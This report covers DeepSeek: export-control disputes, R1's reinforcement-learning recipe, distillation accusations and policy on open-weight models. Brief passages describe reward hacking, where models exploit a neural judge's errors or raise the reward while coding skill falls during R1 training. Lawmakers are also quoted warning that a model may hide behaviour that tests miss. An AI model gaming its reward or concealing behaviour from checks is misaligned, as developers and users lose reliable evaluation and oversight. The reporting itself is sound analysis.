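If DeepSeek got its results with smuggled chips, the controls failed in a different way, through poor enforcement. Amodei inferred that any H100s among the 50,000 chips must have reached DeepSeek illegally, since the US had barred them from China from the start. The H800s had probably arrived before their ban, and Nvidia could still legally sell the H20 to China in January 2025. Nvidia said DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant".

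The accusations have since become more specific. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling "farfetched", but promised to follow up any tip. Two months later another US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells.

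None of these officials has published evidence. DeepSeek could resolve the question for V4 by naming the chips it used, as it did for V3. The accusations don't affect V3's $5.576 million figure much, because the calculation is consistent with 2,048 legally purchased H800s. They matter a great deal for V4, because training on smuggled Blackwells would be evidence for tighter enforcement, while training on old H800s would be evidence that the controls can't do much.

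### The test of 2026

Amodei described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4-Pro trailed the best models "by approximately 3 to 6 months". These estimates come from competitors with opposite incentives, and DeepSeek's rests on reasoning benchmarks, where its models do better than on difficult agent tasks. Even so, the gap plainly hadn't widened. Amodei had expected it to. He wrote that many companies could make good reasoning models only because the method was new, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true", but DeepSeek could still make them in April 2026.

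If export controls are failing, chips may not be the reason. Chinese developers also train on the outputs of American models, which could undercut the controls, according to the Reuters report *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

DeepSeek has meanwhile moved a good part of its work to Huawei chips, at least for running models. In October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software behind its services, which supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). In December it added the code that serves V4.1-Flash to customers on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives DeepSeek's performance figures. With an average input of about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first word is 277 milliseconds, and the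 model then writes 138 tokens a second. Each chip processes 26,030 new input tokens a second, or 929,600 if the count includes the 97.2% of input tokens that were already in the cache.

DeepSeek has tried to train models on Huawei chips but has so far relied on Nvidia for training, according to a Bloomberg report that Сизов translated in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (2026). The same report describes a plan for at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek wants more, but a shortage of advanced memory limits Huawei's output, and the order may take over a year to fill. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to use the chips to serve users and has no current plans to train on them. Liang has told investors that training on domestic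 chips is a priority and that Huawei could start delivering chips for it in late 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

Huawei rates the 950DT at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half the speed of an H800. At those ratings, the planned 160,000 chips would equal about 80,000 H800s. That is far more than V3 needed, but far fewer than the millions of chips in Amodei's argument. The evidence favours Amodei on this point, because DeepSeek is willing to buy more chips than its supplier can make.

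The US government has conceded that controls on shipments weren't enough. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries. Suppliers of advanced chips to a data centre now need a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

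US chip curbs are already affecting other Chinese labs. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Zhipu's next flagship model is late, though one source blamed the delay partly on American labs' defences against distillation. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, includes DeepSeek among the labs that could slow down, but adds that the curbs give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed how much computing power it rents abroad, if any.

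Officials set the rule's threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H800 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H800s. Repeating the whole V3 run on that many chips would take about five months at the same speed per chip. Pre-training V4-Pro on them would take fourteen months.

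## What changed when DeepSeek released R1's weights and training method?

OpenAI showed with its o1 model in 2024 that a language model gets much better at maths and code if it learns to reason at length before answering. But OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought and did not publish the training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which roughly matched o1 on maths and coding tests, and a paper on how to train such a model. After that, anyone with a good open model could turn it into a reasoning model for a few thousand dollars.

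### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how they gave V3's base model problems with answers that a program could check, by comparing a final number or running code against tests. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The training included no worked solutions. The researchers also avoided using a second neural network as the judge, because a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes during long training.

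The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers (16 for R1-Zero).
2. The program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. The software computes each answer's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

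Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With three correct answers, each gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all.

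The usual algorithm, PPO, needs a second model, typically about as big as the first, to predict the final reward from a half-written answer. The second model takes a lot of memory, and the reward is hard to predict when the first model may reverse itself a page later. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so GRPO's main advantage was that it was cheaper and easier to use.

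R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in 10,400 training steps. Its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek's researchers called one passage containing such words an "aha moment".

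Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that V3's base model already produced passages of self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's pre-training data contained much written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning probably strengthened habits that the base model had picked up from the web, which makes the result less mysterious, though still remarkable. Liu and colleagues also argued that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives too much weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

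### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained R1 in four steps:

1. **Worked examples.** It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions. Most of the raw material came from R1-Zero, and human annotators and V3 rewrote it.
2. **Reinforcement learning** on checkable problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
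3. **Selected samples.** The model from step 2 wrote many answers, and the researchers kept the correct, readable ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning samples. They added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
4. **A final round** of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

Training on the worked examples reduced the model's ability at maths. Its AIME score was 59.0% after step 1, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 74.0%. The final round hardly changed maths but raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges the quality of answers, from 62.1% to 87.6%. That round used neural networks to score helpfulness only in its last 400 training steps, because longer training with them raised the reward while coding performance fell. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on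 GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%).

### Reasoning for a few thousand dollars

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on the 800,000 samples, without reinforcement learning. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The table gives DeepSeek's results for three of the six models.

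| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 2061 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 2029 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 1820 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 1633 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 1691 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 954 |

The o1 scores are the ones OpenAI reported, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from China. R1 was well behind o1 on factual recall (30.1% against 47.0% on SimpleQA). All these models are now far behind the best current models.

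DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen 32B, a weaker base model than R1's, without using R1's samples. The model scored 47.0% on AIME, much lower than when it was trained on R1's samples.

Clark, in *Import AI 397*, called these distilled models the most underhyped part of the release. He argued that if fewer than a million samples can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, a government that wants to limit reasoning models can't rely on controlling chips and electricity alone. It must also stop the samples from leaking, which means policing the websites and services where people use reasoning models. OpenAI had made leaks harder by hiding o1's reasoning. But Clark called R1's release "a one-way ratchet forward", since nobody can take the model back and anyone can download it and generate as many samples as they like.

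The arithmetic supports him. The samples average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set is about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on it two or three times. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Qwen 32B took 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. At V3's speed per chip, that is 1,300 to 2,000 GPU-hours, or $2,700 to $4,000 at $2 an hour. One eight-chip server could do it in seven to eleven days, which is far too small a job for chip controls to catch.

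The word "ordinary" is too loose, though Clark does write "sufficiently powerful base model" further down. The Qwen and Llama models had already taken a great deal of computing power to train, and the smallest one stayed poor at science even after fine-tuning. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* similarly argues that reinforcement learning needs a very strong base model to work well. Chip controls can therefore still limit who trains the best base models, but not who turns an existing model into a reasoning model.

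### Replications

The following month, Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 399* that the startup Prime Intellect had released 1.4 million samples for training reasoning models. He took this as proof of his prediction, and it does show that such data is easy to make with R1. The newsletter's other example fits his prediction less well. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had fine-tuned Qwen 32B on 1,000 samples in under half an hour on 16 chips, and reached about 57% on AIME with a trick that makes the model think longer. So 800,000 samples was a large overestimate of what it takes. But their samples came from a Google model that showed its reasoning, not from R1, so others would have learned to turn existing models into reasoning models without DeepSeek, though perhaps more slowly.

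Other researchers repeated the reinforcement learning. Within days, Jiayi Pan at Berkeley trained a 3-billion-parameter model to check its own work on a number puzzle, for about $30. The task was narrow, but the experiment confirmed that the published method works outside DeepSeek. Meta reportedly set up teams to study R1, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models*. Reproducing R1 exactly was harder, because DeepSeek had not released the training data or the full details of its training process. Fortune (2025) described Open-R1, a project to fill in those gaps.

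In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Miles Brundage thought people were exaggerating what was new. He had worked at OpenAI and had seen competitors match each of its advances within months or at most a few years, usually for much less money. He believed this happens because building strong AI takes only computing power and skilled people, not a secret the United States could protect. He still wanted strict chip controls because reasoning models need a lot of computing power every time someone uses them, so the controls would limit how many people China could serve, though they wouldn't shut it out.

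The replications fit Brundage's account slightly better than Clark's, because the 1,000-sample result didn't depend on R1. Their policy views are closer than they seem. Both expect the ability to spread regardless of chip policy, but Brundage also gives a reason to control chips anyway.

### Did DeepSeek distil American models?

R1's MIT licence lets anyone train other models on R1's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors from training on their models' outputs, and both accuse DeepSeek of doing so.

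In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish that evidence. Guo and colleagues later acknowledged that V3 may have learned indirectly from answers written by OpenAI's models in its web data. They deny only that they deliberately added such answers in the last phase of pre-training. Still, OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could hardly have copied it wholesale. R1's method also doesn't depend on OpenAI's outputs, since Pan's experiment needed none.

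Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) makes a more specific accusation. It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic attributes only about 150,000 of those exchanges, less than 1%, to DeepSeek, based on request metadata and other evidence. Outsiders can rely only on Anthropic's description, and Anthropic competes with all three labs.

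If the number is right, 150,000 exchanges are too few to account for DeepSeek's base models, which it trained on tens of trillions of tokens. They could still have helped with post-training, where 1,000 good samples can make a visible difference. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which would get more training value from each exchange.

The published rebuttals are mostly general. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article on a later accusation against Alibaba, quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate. It objects to the fake accounts and the violations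 of its terms, which Tian's argument doesn't address.

The accusations have since spread to other labs. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of model distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The same month, the US National Security Agency and other agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). EconoTimes adds that the disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to the practice.

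### The case for open weights, and against

Researchers benefit most clearly from open weights. Liu and colleagues could test DeepSeek's claim about the "aha moment" only because they could run V3's base model themselves. Businesses can adapt an open model, keep their customers' data on their own servers and continue using the model after its developer withdraws it. Open weights also hold prices down, because any hosting company can offer the same model.

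The price advantage is smaller than it looks in some cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025, all of which DeepSeek has since replaced. It found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. It also found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse than American ones. CAISI belongs to a government that promotes American AI, but DeepSeek's own account also raises safety concerns. Guo and colleagues rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, and better when DeepSeek adds a separate system to control risks. They warn that further training could undo the protections in a public model.

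Further training can remove censorship too. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives far more often than American models did, even when CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. It is hard to let users remove censorship without also letting them remove safeguards, because a developer who could lock safeguards into a public model could lock in censorship as well.

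Congress worries most about dependence on a Chinese supplier. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report by their Republican chairmen. The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. They also warn that a model's behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary tests may not detect.

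That last warning is the better argument, because a company can inspect a model's weights for years without finding a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. The Huawei comparison is weaker, because weights on an American server can run without their Chinese developer's involvement. DoorDash, the delivery company, told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). That is inconvenient, but much less disruptive than replacing the equipment in a phone network. The committees also concede that no American open model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

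### Who uses the models

Nobody has a full count of how much DeepSeek's models are used, because a company can download the weights without telling anyone. In December 2025, OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, published a study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It found that DeepSeek's models had processed about 14 trillion tokens on the service over the previous year, more than any other open-weight family. The figure is a year old, and it leaves out DeepSeek's own app and everyone who runs the models privately.

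The House report contains more recent examples, but they provide little evidence about DeepSeek. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 customer exchanges a day, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Prokerala notes that spending figures therefore reveal little about use. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the committees' description of their cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive".

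### Restrictions

Governments first targeted DeepSeek's app. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). An early US Senate bill also covered the DeepSeek app and successor services from High-Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*.

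The US order now in force is broader. The Department of Homeland Security dated it 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October. It requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). Read broadly, that could include a Llama model fine-tuned on R1's answers. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order exempts national security systems. It doesn't restrict private companies or individuals.

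John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, wants to go further. In *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), he promotes a bill to bar federal systems from using any AI model from a "foreign adversary" country. The bill had not passed as of October. The chairmen's November report also recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open models to replace them. The report does not impose a ban, and *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a caution to American firms.

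China may restrict DeepSeek's future releases. In October 2026 it drafted export controls on AI that exempt technology already public, so R1, V4 and the methods in DeepSeek's papers should stay free to use. Models that DeepSeek has not yet released might not be exempt, which could give the Chinese government a say in whether DeepSeek can publish their weights.
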